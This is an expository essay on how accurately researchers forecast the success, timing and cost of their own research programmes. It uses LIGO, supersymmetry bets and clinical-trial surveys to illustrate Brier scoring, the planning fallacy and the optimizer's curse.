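# How Reliably Researchers Judge the Promise of Their Own Technical Agendas

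## What researchers predict about their own work and how predictions are scored

People who lead long research programmes regularly predict that the work will succeed, and often when. The physicist Kip Thorne co-founded the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), the American part of an effort to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time that general relativity predicts. In the 1995 review article *Gravitational Waves*, Thorne wrote that the detectors then under construction should pick up their first waves "in 2001 or several years thereafter". LIGO did not observe one until 14 September 2015, according to Thorne's Nobel lecture, *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, III* (2017).

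An *agenda* is a sustained research programme built on one technical approach to a stated goal. LIGO, for example, aimed to detect gravitational waves by bouncing laser light along arms several kilometres long and watching for tiny changes in their length. An *agenda-holder* is a person who founded, leads or has staked a career on an agenda. A *self-forecast* is an agenda-holder's prediction about the success, timing or cost of their own work, while an *outside forecast* comes from someone with no stake in it. Funders rely heavily on self-forecasts, partly because the agenda-holder often knows the work better than anyone else. How much weight these forecasts deserve is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

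### Five claims inside "promising"

A researcher who calls their own approach promising may be making any of five claims: that the goal can be reached, that this approach will reach it, that it will do so by a certain date, that it will do so at a certain cost, and that it will do better than the alternatives. They can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

Thorne was right that gravitational waves were detectable and that laser interferometers would detect them. The 1995 article acknowledged that LIGO's first instruments might not be sensitive enough, but said Thorne and his colleagues were "quite confident" that a "plethora" of waves would turn up as the instruments improved. This is roughly what happened, and *10 Years of GW Astronomy* counts well over 200 further detections since the first. Thorne was much less accurate about dates. In May 1981, according to The Wire's *Scientists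 Claim Sensational Detection of Gravitational Waves* (2016), Thorne bet the astrophysicist Jeremiah Ostriker a case of red wine that at least two experimental groups would detect the waves before 1 January 2000. The 1995 forecast implied a wait of six years or somewhat more, but the wait was twenty. Thorne repeated the 2001 date almost word for word in a later lecture, *Gravitational Radiation*.

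Princeton Alumni Weekly puts the LIGO effort at 40 years and $1 billion, but scoring a cost forecast requires both the final cost and an early estimate, and people usually remember only one of them. Comparing LIGO with the alternatives is harder still. Its main rival was the resonant bar, a block of metal weighing several tons that rings faintly when a gravitational wave passes. In 1995 the best network of bars had a noise level of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the scale physicists use for wave strength, and the wave that LIGO eventually detected had a strength of 10⁻²¹, some 600 times smaller. LIGO's interferometers won, but nobody observed what the bars might have achieved with the same budget.

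Sometimes the most basic claim fails. In 2000 a group of physicists bet on whether experimenters would find, within ten years, at least one of the particles predicted by a theory called supersymmetry. *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac*, published in Nautilus, reports that none had appeared at the Large Hadron Collider, the world's biggest particle accelerator, when the bet was settled 16 years after it was made. The collider itself worked, but better engineering cannot find a particle that does not exist or is beyond the machine's reach.

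### Scoring a set of forecasts

A project with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five, so a single failure is little evidence that a forecast of 80% was wrong. Scoring researchers' predictions therefore requires many forecasts, each with a stated probability.

A hypothetical research director gives each of ten projects an 80% chance of success, and four succeed. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Hers is poor, because projects she put at 80% succeeded 40% of the time. If she overestimates year after year, she has an *optimism bias*, a systematic tendency to predict better results than occur. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the projects that succeed than to those that fail. She has shown none, since she gave all ten the same probability.

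The *Brier score* combines both qualities in one number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its common form, it is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. Each of Ann's four successes adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to her total, and each of her six failures adds 0.8² = 0.64, so her average is 0.40. She would have scored better by saying 40% every time, which gives 0.24, or by expressing complete ignorance with 50% every time, which gives 0.25.

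The rule also has a property that makes it hard to game. It is *strictly proper*, which means, as *Calibration in Context* (2026) sets out, that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they really hold. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for success and for failure separately, which doubles every number given here.)

The 40% in this example is a *base rate*, the share of comparable projects that succeeded. Here it comes from hindsight, but a real forecaster has to take it from a *reference class*, a set of past projects chosen as comparable. The choice of class can greatly change the base rate. In 1995, a sceptic could plausibly have placed LIGO among attempts to detect gravitational waves directly, which had a dismal record. *Long Journey toward the Detection of Gravitational Waves* (2018) recounts that the pioneer Joseph Weber had announced a detection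 that nobody could reproduce. A supporter could just as plausibly have placed LIGO among large physics instruments in general.

A second director, Ben, judges the same ten projects. He gives 95% to the four that go on to succeed and 70% to the six that fail. His average forecast is also 80%, so he is as overconfident as Ann overall, but he ranks every success above every failure. His Brier score is 0.295, which is better than Ann's but worse than the 0.25 he would have received by forecasting 50% for every project. No set of forecasts averaging 80% could have scored better than about 0.267 on these projects. Yet a funder with money for four of them would find Ben's forecasts much more useful than a forecast of 50% for each.

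A standard piece of algebra pulls the two qualities apart. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and write *p* for that probability, *q* for the share of the group that succeeded, *w* for the group's share of all forecasts and *ȳ* for the overall success rate. Then, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives,

$$\text{Brier} = \sum w\,(p-q)^2 \;-\; \sum w\,(q-\bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

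The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination and is subtracted, so better discrimination lowers the score. The last term is the uncertainty in the outcomes (0.24 in this example), which no forecaster can change.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 80% for all | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ben: 95% or 70% | 0.295 | 0.24 | 0.295 |
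| 50% for all | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ben, less 40 points: 55% or 30% | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.135 |

Ben's miscalibration is worse than Ann's, although both are 40 points too high on average, because he gave 70% to a group in which nothing succeeded and squaring gives large gaps extra weight. The bottom row matters more in practice, because outsiders can correct stable overconfidence but can't supply a ranking the forecaster never had. A funder who knew from experience that Ben's forecasts run 40 points high could subtract 40 points from each and get a score of 0.135, far better than forecasting the base rate would. The same subtraction turns Ann's forecasts into a flat 40%, which the funder could have had without asking her.

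A good calibration record can be nearly worthless, because a forecaster who always states the base rate "achieves good calibration but zero discrimination" (*The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, 2026). The base rate is still the benchmark that matters. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in forecasting contests, calls the base rate's score "the score to beat".

Luck can also affect the results. If Ann's ten projects had each had an independent 80% chance of success, four or fewer would have succeeded less than 1% of the time, so she probably was overconfident. If six had succeeded, the evidence of overconfidence would have been weak, because six or fewer successes would happen by chance about 12% of the time. Projects within one agenda are also rarely independent. If they all rest on the same idea, ten failures may be little more evidence of overconfidence than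 one.

### Why old forecasts resist scoring

Few researchers with technical agendas have left a record of even ten numerical probabilities. Luke Muehlhauser ran into this problem while researching, for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead have been. He reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he had learned little of value. The existing evaluations of large collections of forecasts all had serious defects, and he was also disappointed by a new one he commissioned, which aimed to cover at least 400 forecasts.

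Vague wording was one obstacle to scoring forecasts. A 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can say how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. By contrast, a reader can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Judges can also misread a clear statement. The commissioned evaluation treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, so it marked a 1975 description of the deep-space antennas that would be operating in 1985 as 13 years off because the antennas already existed in 1972.

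Most of the forecasts carried no probability either. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. Words such as "likely" are too vague to replace a number. Muehlhauser repeats an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. In 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy seems to have taken it as encouragement.

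Muehlhauser also complained that reliable data for checking a forecast may not exist, that there is usually no simple baseline to compare it with, that the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, that the studies could not show which methods improved accuracy, and that their relevance to grantmaking was doubtful. He thought Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasting came closest to avoiding these problems. In that study, the experts' "long-term" probabilities were off by roughly 16 percentage points on average and accounted for about 13% of the variation in outcomes, hardly worse than their short-term record. But "long-term" mostly meant three to five years, and many agendas take decades. Holden Karnofsky was more positive about the long-range record in a 2022 essay, "The track record of futurists seems … fine", which is listed in EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*.

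Self-forecasts are also hard to score because many are *conditional forecasts*, predictions that apply only if a stated condition holds, such as a level of funding. The date Thorne predicted in 1995 depended on his estimates of the wave sources being "approximately correct". If they were wrong, the forecast was never tested. His estimates for merging neutron stars do not look too optimistic, since the first such merger that LIGO observed was closer to Earth than the project had expected. For black holes, the estimated rates were still uncertain by a factor of about a thousand in the following years, and a pair of black holes produced the first signal. Scoring the date as a miss seems fair, though a determined defender could still dispute it.

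Unstated conditions make forecasts harder to score than stated ones do. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference audience that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) noted on the tenth anniversary that he had not. The project he founded began only in 2013 and received €607 million of the €1 billion it had been promised, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Markram's promise, as quoted, set no condition about money, so the shortfall does not excuse the forecast if we assume that a forecaster who omits such a condition has in effect predicted that the money will come. That reading is strict, but without it almost no failed self-forecast would count as failed.

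Sources can disagree about how a forecast was worded. In the early 1970s, before joining the effort, Thorne co-wrote a textbook that dismissed the laser interferometer. In the Nobel lecture, Thorne remembered the book's phrase as "not promising". Physics Today's *Kip Thorne* quotes page 1014 as saying "little experimental interest", and *Long Journey toward the Detection of Gravitational Waves* gives the wording as "interferometric detection isn't a practical way of doing gravitational wave astronomy". All three versions are pessimistic, so this outside forecast was wrong whichever one is accurate. In other cases, a difference in wording this large would change a forecast's score from correct to incorrect.

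A public forecast does not always express a belief. In 1995 Thorne bet a team of researchers that they would not simulate a merger of two black holes before LIGO detected its first gravitational wave. "I was trying to goad them into working harder," he explained in Caltech Magazine's *The Universe Has Spoken*. Researchers who discuss their own agendas with funders or staff have similar reasons to say something other than what they think.

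The most damaging problem is how examples are selected. Muehlhauser observed that writers list a few prescient forecasts if they believe in long-range forecasting and a few embarrassing ones if they doubt it. LIGO is famous because it won a Nobel Prize, and the Human Brain Project because it publicly fell short. A sample of five famous successes and five famous failures gives a success rate of 50%, whatever the true rate was. Agendas that faded away after a few years left few quotable predictions, and hardly anyone has looked for them.

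### What different kinds of evidence can show

Surveys avoid most of these problems. Investigators ask many researchers to estimate the probability of a given outcome in an ongoing project, such as a clinical trial, and then compare the estimates with the result. This lets them measure calibration and discrimination. But a single trial with a fixed end date is a much smaller thing to judge than a research agenda, and the researchers who agree to answer may not be typical.

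Company records can cover every project a firm took on, including failures, with forecasts written down before the outcomes were known. But firms use those forecasts to decide what to fund. Projects with low forecasts never run, so the remaining forecasts span a narrower range, which makes discrimination (the ability to tell better projects from worse ones) look weaker than it was. Choosing the highest forecasts also favors those that were too high by chance, so the chosen projects tend to fall short of their forecasts even if the forecasters were unbiased.

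Case histories are the only source that covers whole agendas over decades, and they can show which of the five claims failed and why. However, they seldom include a probability, and they can't be used to estimate a base rate. They provide some evidence when a pattern recurs across several fields, but counting hits and misses among famous cases provides very little.

Comparing researchers with outsiders can help show whether an error comes from having a stake in the work or from the difficulty of the question. If everyone in 1995 expected gravitational waves to be detected by about 2001, Thorne's missed prediction would be weak evidence that researchers judge their own agendas worse than outsiders do. Such comparisons are fair only when both groups answer the same questions at the same time, because Brier scores from easy and hard questions are not comparable. Even then, insiders usually know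 things that outsiders do not, so equal scores could mean either that inside knowledge does not improve predictions or that bias cancels out the improvement.

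## Why agenda-holders might misjudge their work, and why they might know best

Agenda-holders might overrate their work because they plan badly, need money, or have already worked on it for years, or because people tend to work on whatever they rate most highly. These explanations are compatible, but they call for different corrections. For example, rewarding accuracy might discourage inflated promises in grant applications but would do little to prevent honest mistakes. There is also a reasonable case that agenda-holders are the best judges available.

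### Planning from the inside

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) described a *planning fallacy*, in which people underestimate the time or cost of their own project while knowing that similar projects overran. Their first example was scientists and writers. They attributed the error to people relying mostly on the *inside view*, which starts from the project's own steps, staff and foreseeable difficulties. People do this even when they have the record of similar projects and could take the *outside view* by asking how long such projects usually last. Kahneman and Tversky thought that detailed knowledge of a project or intense involvement in it, both of which agenda-holders usually have, could make that record seem irrelevant.

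*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes how Kahneman himself underestimated how long a project would take. In 1976 he was on a team writing a school curriculum on decision-making. After about a year, everyone on the team wrote down how much longer they thought a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished some eight years later. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the expert's comparison "surely a fluke" and said that it should not count as evidence for the outside view (forecasting from the results of similar projects).

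Better evidence comes from five experiments by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked each for a predicted submission date, a best-case date and a worst-case date.

| Forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Submitted by the date | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
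| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% | 0.73 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | 0.77 |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% | 0.72 |

The averages make the students' forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were, because they leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. But predicted and actual times were highly correlated, so students who expected to take longer generally did. Like Ben's forecasts in the earlier example, theirs were badly biased but useful for ranking.

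The students might have named early dates to impress the interviewer. To check, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students about tasks for the coming week and told some of them that the study would test how accurate their predictions were. The warning made no difference. On average, students were 74% certain they would finish their academic tasks on time, but they finished only 37% of them on time. When another group thought aloud while predicting, about 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, 3% about possible obstacles and 1% about past problems.

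If neglect of the record causes the bias, making people use the record should remove it. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students with no special instructions predicted they would finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Students who first recalled when they had finished similar assignments were still a day too optimistic. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and describe how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. However, their individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by 1.9 days on average against 1.8 for the students with no special instructions. They were too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic.

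The last experiment shows that neglect of past performance can't be the whole difference between insiders and outsiders. Other students predicted when the uninstructed students would finish. On average they said 8.5 days, which was too pessimistic, and they referred to past performance far more often than the students doing the work. But observers who saw only the students' plans, and nothing about their past, still predicted 8.0 days. More than half of them mentioned possible problems, compared with about a tenth of the students themselves.

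A thesis or an hour's exercise also has obvious precedents, whereas many agendas do not. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little relevant record to consult. If agenda-holders who had carefully studied comparable programmes were just as optimistic as those who had not, the planning fallacy would be a poor explanation of bad forecasts about agendas.

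### Five steps at 80%

Detailed plans can mislead for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose an agenda has five steps, all necessary, and each has an 80% chance of working whatever happens to the others. The chance that all five work is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If an agenda depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 33%. A researcher who considers the steps one at a time may still feel about 80% confident in the whole. With ten such steps, the chance is 11%. Schedules have the same problem. A project facing twenty independent possible setbacks, each with a 5% chance of happening, has a 64% chance of at least one. Kahneman and Tversky warned that adding a margin for delay rarely fixes this, because the adjusted figure tends to stay too close to the original.

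Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also understate an agenda's chances. If one fact about nature decides all five steps, the chance of overall success may be as high as 80%. Researchers also work around failures. If each step has an independent backup that is just as likely to work, the chance of completing each step rises to 96%, and the chance of completing the whole agenda rises to 82%. A sceptic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough "necessary" steps and ignoring the alternatives.

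Investigators could test for this error by asking agenda-holders to estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones work, and separately the probability of overall success. If the overall estimate matched the product of the step estimates, the agenda-holders would not be making this error, although they could still be overestimating the probability of every step.

### Choosing the most promising option

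Researchers with none of these weaknesses would still tend to overrate their own agendas. Suppose a researcher chooses among ten equally good agendas. Each of her estimates is unbiased and equals the agenda's true value plus an independent error, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. She works on the agenda with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favour because the true values are equal.

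The size of the effect depends on the largest of the ten errors. If *F(x)* is the probability that one error falls below *x*, the probability that all ten do is *F(x)*¹⁰. The largest error averages about 1.54*s*. Suppose each agenda has a 20% chance of success and her errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, she will put her chosen agenda's chance at about 35%. She will also underrate the other nine by about 2 points each, because the ten errors average zero, so her own agenda will look well ahead of the others even though all ten are equally likely to succeed.

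James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures for the overestimate, which is 0.56*s* with two equal options and 0.85*s* with three. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2*s* with thirty.

The options need not be equal. Write *V* for an estimate and *μ* for a true value, and let *c* be the chosen option and *b* the one that is really best. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so *V_c* ≥ *V_b*. The best option has the highest true value, so *μ_b* ≥ *μ_c*. Therefore

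$$V_c-\mu_c \;\geq\; V_b-\mu_b$$

The estimates are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, must average zero or more. The average overestimate shrinks slowly as the real differences between options grow. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54*s* on average. Smith and Winkler originally printed this figure as 0.22*s* and corrected it in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation.

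The selection effect is weaker when the estimates share errors. If a researcher is too optimistic about a technique that all ten agendas use, all ten estimates rise together, and choosing the highest adds less to the error. The estimates are still biased by the researcher's optimism about the technique, but selection did not cause that bias.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the "curse" is the inflated estimate and does not mean the decision was bad. The researcher above loses nothing by picking one of ten equal agendas. The 35% estimate does harm when she or her funder uses it to set a budget or turn down something else.

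If selection explains agenda-holders' optimism, the optimism should be strongest where they had many options and little evidence, and people whose managers assigned them to a project should not show it. The students with the computer exercise were too optimistic even though they had no choice of task, so selection cannot explain their error. Selection may matter much more for agendas, which researchers usually choose for themselves.

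The remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what was known beforehand. Let *m* be the average true value of comparable agendas (the prior mean) and *τ*² the variance of their true values (the prior variance). If those values and the errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate after seeing *V* is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(V-m)$$

The fraction, prior variance divided by total variance, is the share of an agenda's apparent lead that is likely to be real. In the example, the agendas were all equal, so *τ* is zero and the estimate of 35% falls back to 20%. If true chances of success also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the fraction would be one half and the estimate would fall to 27.5%.

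When every estimate is equally noisy, the correction lowers the top option's score but doesn't change which option ranks first. When some estimates are noisier than others, it can. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but random errors have produced labels from 36 to 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box labelled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50. Choosing an untested agenda for its very high estimate may be a similar mistake.

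Smith and Winkler's correction removes the average disappointment if the prior is right, which is hard to ensure. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. The usual answer is a base rate from a reference class, and reference class forecasting formalises this. But reasonable people can choose very different classes, as LIGO's case showed. If the prior mean is too low, the correction will underrate the work of a researcher who really has found something better.

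### Promises and effort already spent

Some forecasters exaggerate deliberately. *From Nobel Prize to project management* distinguishes optimism bias, which is psychological, from strategic misrepresentation, which is political. An applicant who privately expects a 30% chance of success may write as though it were 60% if rivals are also exaggerating, because an honest estimate could lose them the grant.

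The winning proposal in a competition can be too optimistic even when nobody exaggerates. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder is likely to be one that underestimated its costs, and it may lose money on the contract. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Gelman notes that it is mathematically similar to the optimizer's curse. A funder who picks the cheapest or most promising of many honest proposals should likewise expect it to cost more or deliver less than promised.

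Forecasts made when agenda-holders have nothing to gain could help distinguish sincere optimism from the effect of incentives. If agenda-holders gave much lower probabilities in confidence than in grant applications, incentives would be the likely cause. If their confidential forecasts were equally high, the optimism would probably be sincere, although a founder who has repeated a promise for years may have come to believe it. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalized for doing so, and the students in the experiments were not competing for grants. Optimism therefore does not require a financial motive, but neither observation shows how much money adds to it when a laboratory's survival depends on funding.

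Effort already spent could have a separate effect. Admitting that an agenda is unlikely to work is harder after fifteen years than after one, so an agenda-holder may lower a forecast by less than the evidence warrants. Missed predictions are easy to explain away. When Buehler and colleagues asked students why they and their friends had finished projects late, the students gave more temporary and more specific causes for their own lateness than for their friends'. Someone who puts each missed date down to a one-off problem has little reason to change the next one. (The students chose which episodes to describe, so they may have picked unusual ones.)

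It is hard to test whether years of effort make researchers more optimistic about their agenda, because people who lose confidence tend to leave. Those still working on it after ten years would be unusually optimistic even if effort had changed nobody's mind. A fair test would follow the same researchers from the start, including those who left, and check whether their forecasts respond less to bad results over time.

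Continuing a project can be sensible even when starting it was a mistake, so it doesn't prove that someone has fallen for the sunk cost fallacy. If a founder has spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a result that will be worth $5 million, the project should never have started, but spending the last $1 million is sensible. The founder would be wrong, however, to think success more likely because $9 million has already been spent.

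### What agenda-holders know

Agenda-holders often have evidence that outsiders lack. They have seen unpublished results, and they know whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because somebody contaminated a sample. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't fully explain it, such as how to get good readings from an unreliable instrument. A reviewer can't easily judge such skill from a proposal.

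Under the shrinkage formula, researchers with better private knowledge should correct their estimates less. In the example where true chances varied by 10 points, a researcher with errors of 10 points had to cut an estimate of 35% to 27.5%, halfway to the base rate of 20%. If private knowledge halves the errors to 5 points, the researcher keeps four fifths of the gap between the estimate and the base rate, and the corrected figure is 32%. An outsider who insisted on 20% would be ignoring useful information. But researchers who merely feel well informed will also claim that their estimates need less correction.

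The computer exercise shows that people can be right to expect to do better than they have in the past. The students recalled usually finishing assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline. In this exercise, those with one week finished about 2.7 days early on average, and those with two weeks about 4.9 days early. Buehler and colleagues point out that students who relied on their recalled record would have been far too pessimistic. The students' plans were informative, though the students relied on them a little too heavily.

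Wilson and VanderWeele argue in *Rational Optimism* (2024) that optimism can be rational when it rests on facts about a person's resources or on what that person can do. Agenda-holders can affect how their work turns out, so one who intends to work hard, change methods when necessary and recruit good people can reasonably expect a better result than an average group would get. But this justifies confidence only about things that effort can influence, and effort could not have produced the supersymmetric particles that physicists failed to find.

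A forecast might also help bring about the success it predicts. Buehler and colleagues suggest that an optimistic date may lead people to finish earlier, even if they miss it. Their data give this little support. Students who had to apply their past experience predicted they would take a day and a half longer than uninstructed students predicted, but the two groups took nearly the same time. Deadlines had a far larger effect. Students with one week took 4.3 days, and those with two weeks took 9.1. But this is a weak test, because the exercise took only an hour and required no money or talented staff, which a founder's confident prediction can attract.

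If agenda-holders are confident because of private knowledge, their forecasts should distinguish good projects from bad ones better than outsiders' forecasts. If an outsider ranked the same projects equally well from public documents, that would be strong evidence that the private knowledge added little.

### The value of persisting against the odds

Overconfident forecasts can benefit a field even when they are bad for the individuals who make them. Suppose there are ten independent approaches to a problem, one with a 12% chance of success and the others with 10% each. If ten well-calibrated teams all choose the best approach, and extra teams on the same approach add nothing, the field has a 12% chance of solving the problem. If each team takes a different approach, the chance is about 66%. Ten overconfident founders, each convinced that their own approach is the best, would spread out this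 way without anyone planning it.

Researchers can spread out too much. Baumann and Martignoni (2011) note that organisations that explore too little are likely to settle early on inferior solutions, but that too much exploration is also suboptimal. Ten teams that never abandon a failing approach waste effort, particularly if another approach has begun to work and needs more people.

A field can benefit from work on an unlikely approach even if the researcher doesn't expect it to succeed. A researcher could pursue an approach while openly giving it a 10% chance of success, and a funder could pay for ten such approaches on that understanding. This depends on enough people being willing to spend twenty years on something they expect to fail. If they aren't, the field may need some overconfidence to sustain a variety of approaches, but a funder can support that variety without basing its budget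 on the researchers' own estimates.

### Five defences of optimism

Benjamin and Kimmelman (2016), in *The research optimist's defense*, consider five reasons why unrealistic optimism among clinical researchers might be harmless. They conclude that each has some force but none is enough to dispel moral concerns about such optimism across a research community. The reasons also apply to technical agendas, some better than others.

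*Agnosticism* is the view that nobody can assess optimism objectively. This is often nearly true for a single agenda, but it is much less convincing for a large set of forecasts with clear outcomes. The thesis students predicted when they would submit, and the course coordinator recorded when they did, so the forecasts could be checked without anyone judging whether the students were being reasonable.

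One explanation, which Benjamin and Kimmelman call *skepticism*, is that researchers are not used to thinking in probabilities, so a forecast of "80%" may only mean "I believe in this project". This is a good reason to distrust a single survey answer, but it can't explain why students also gave wrong estimates when they answered in days, a unit everyone uses.

According to *contrarianism*, unrealistic optimism does good. The argument from variety supports this better than the argument from effort does. But the people who benefit from optimism may not be the people it harms. If patients join a trial because its investigators overrate the treatment, the wider benefits to medicine do not obviously make up for the misunderstanding.

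*Denialism* holds that oversight neutralises any harm. A review panel that knows applicants usually overstate their chances can discount their estimates, but it needs to know by how much, and few panels have a record of past estimates scored against outcomes. A panel that funds the proposals it rates highest will also overrate the winners on average, even if its individual ratings are unbiased, unless it first shrinks those ratings toward the mean. Reviewers from the applicant's field may share that field's errors.

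The computer exercise partly supports *fatalism*, the claim that nothing can be done. Asking a few questions about past experience removed the average bias but left individual predictions as inaccurate as before. This would help a funder set the total budget for fifty projects, where errors in both directions largely cancel, but not decide which of the fifty to support.

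## Probabilities researchers gave for their own trials and papers

The students in the planning experiments had short tasks and little at stake. Two large surveys collected judgements closer to those that funders rely on. In one, scientists about to run clinical trials gave the probability that their own trial would succeed, and in the other, machine learning researchers gave the probability that a leading conference would accept their paper. Both groups answered before anyone knew the result, and their answers could not affect it.

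### Forecasts by people running clinical trials

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues searched the registry ClinicalTrials.gov every month from September 2013 to April 2017 for new trials that had not yet started recruiting. They emailed the principal investigators (the researchers in charge) of 4,443 trials, and 740 replied. Each gave the probability that their trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome (the main measure of whether the treatment works), that it would recruit as many patients as planned, and that it would finish by the date in the registry. The survey took about five minutes and was unpaid.

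By June 2019, 104 of these trials had a known primary result. More trials had known outcomes for recruitment or timing, which appear in the registry sooner.

| Event | Trials | Mean forecast | Actual frequency | Brier score | Brier score of base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive primary result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
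| Finishing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The base-rate column gives the score for assigning every trial the success rate of trials in general. Benjamin and colleagues put that rate at 48.3% for a positive result (derived from published rates of drugs passing each phase of testing), 54.0% for recruitment and 27.3% for timing. In predicting positive results, the investigators did no better than someone who always said 50%. They did much worse in predicting recruitment and timing, although they had most control over these parts of the work.

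The investigators' predictions were worst for timing. A third of them gave at least a 90% chance of finishing on time, but only about one trial in seven finished on time. Even the base rate of 27.3% was too high, probably because it covered only trials that had finished by December 2019, excluding those still running late. The scoring was strict, since a trial that closed a day late or recruited 99 of 100 planned patients counted as a failure. Some investigators may have meant "more or less on time", which would explain part of the gap between predictions and results but is unlikely to explain all of it.

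### Why the ranking matters

The last column of the table measures discrimination as AUC, or "area under the curve". Of the 104 trials with a known primary result, 45 succeeded and 59 did not, which makes 2,655 possible pairs of one success and one failure. The successful trial had the higher forecast in about 76% of those pairs, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

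The investigators had some idea which trials would work, but their Brier score was no better than if they had given every trial a 50% chance, because their overconfidence roughly cancelled out their ability to tell the trials apart. The Brier score is miscalibration plus the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus discrimination. Miscalibration on primary results was 0.064, and the uncertainty was 0.433 × 0.567, or about 0.245. For the score to be 0.25, discrimination must have been about 0.06.

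The same calculation for timing gives a miscalibration of 0.406 and a discrimination term close to zero. When forecasting the science, the investigators were a weaker version of Ben, the overconfident research director whose ranking was still useful. Their timing forecasts were much closer to Ann's, which did not rank the projects at all, so a funder might as well use the base rate for timing.

An AUC of 0.76 does not prove that the investigators had private knowledge, because experts with no part in the trials might have ranked the 104 just as well. Each investigator forecast only one trial, so the AUC compares trials run by different people, and some trials have better prospects for reasons anyone can read in the registry. For example, a late trial of an approved drug is more likely to succeed than a first test of a new one.

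The extreme forecasts suggest that some investigators misunderstood their own designs. About 22% of them put the chance of a positive result at 90% or more. Researchers commonly design a trial to have 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the treatment's effect if it works exactly as well as they assume. Anyone who forecasts 90% for such a trial must expect the treatment to work better than the plan assumes. Another 15% of investigators gave their trial a chance of 10% or less, which is surprising because they were about to run it on patients.

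### How much weight the trial survey can bear

Five out of six investigators never replied. Benjamin and colleagues looked up a random sample of 100 of them and found that their publication records were similar to those of the investigators who did reply. The trials with known primary results were less typical, since only 12% were cancer trials, compared with 43% among the non-respondents, and about twice as many were in phase 3, the large, late stage of testing. The Brier score of 0.25 is therefore based on very little evidence about cancer research.

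The 104 results are also the first that came out. Positive results and results from trials that run smoothly tend to appear sooner. If the other trials did worse, the investigators as a whole were more overoptimistic than the table shows. In one check, Benjamin and colleagues found that forecasts about recruitment and timing were somewhat more accurate within the 104 than in the larger samples, which is consistent with this.

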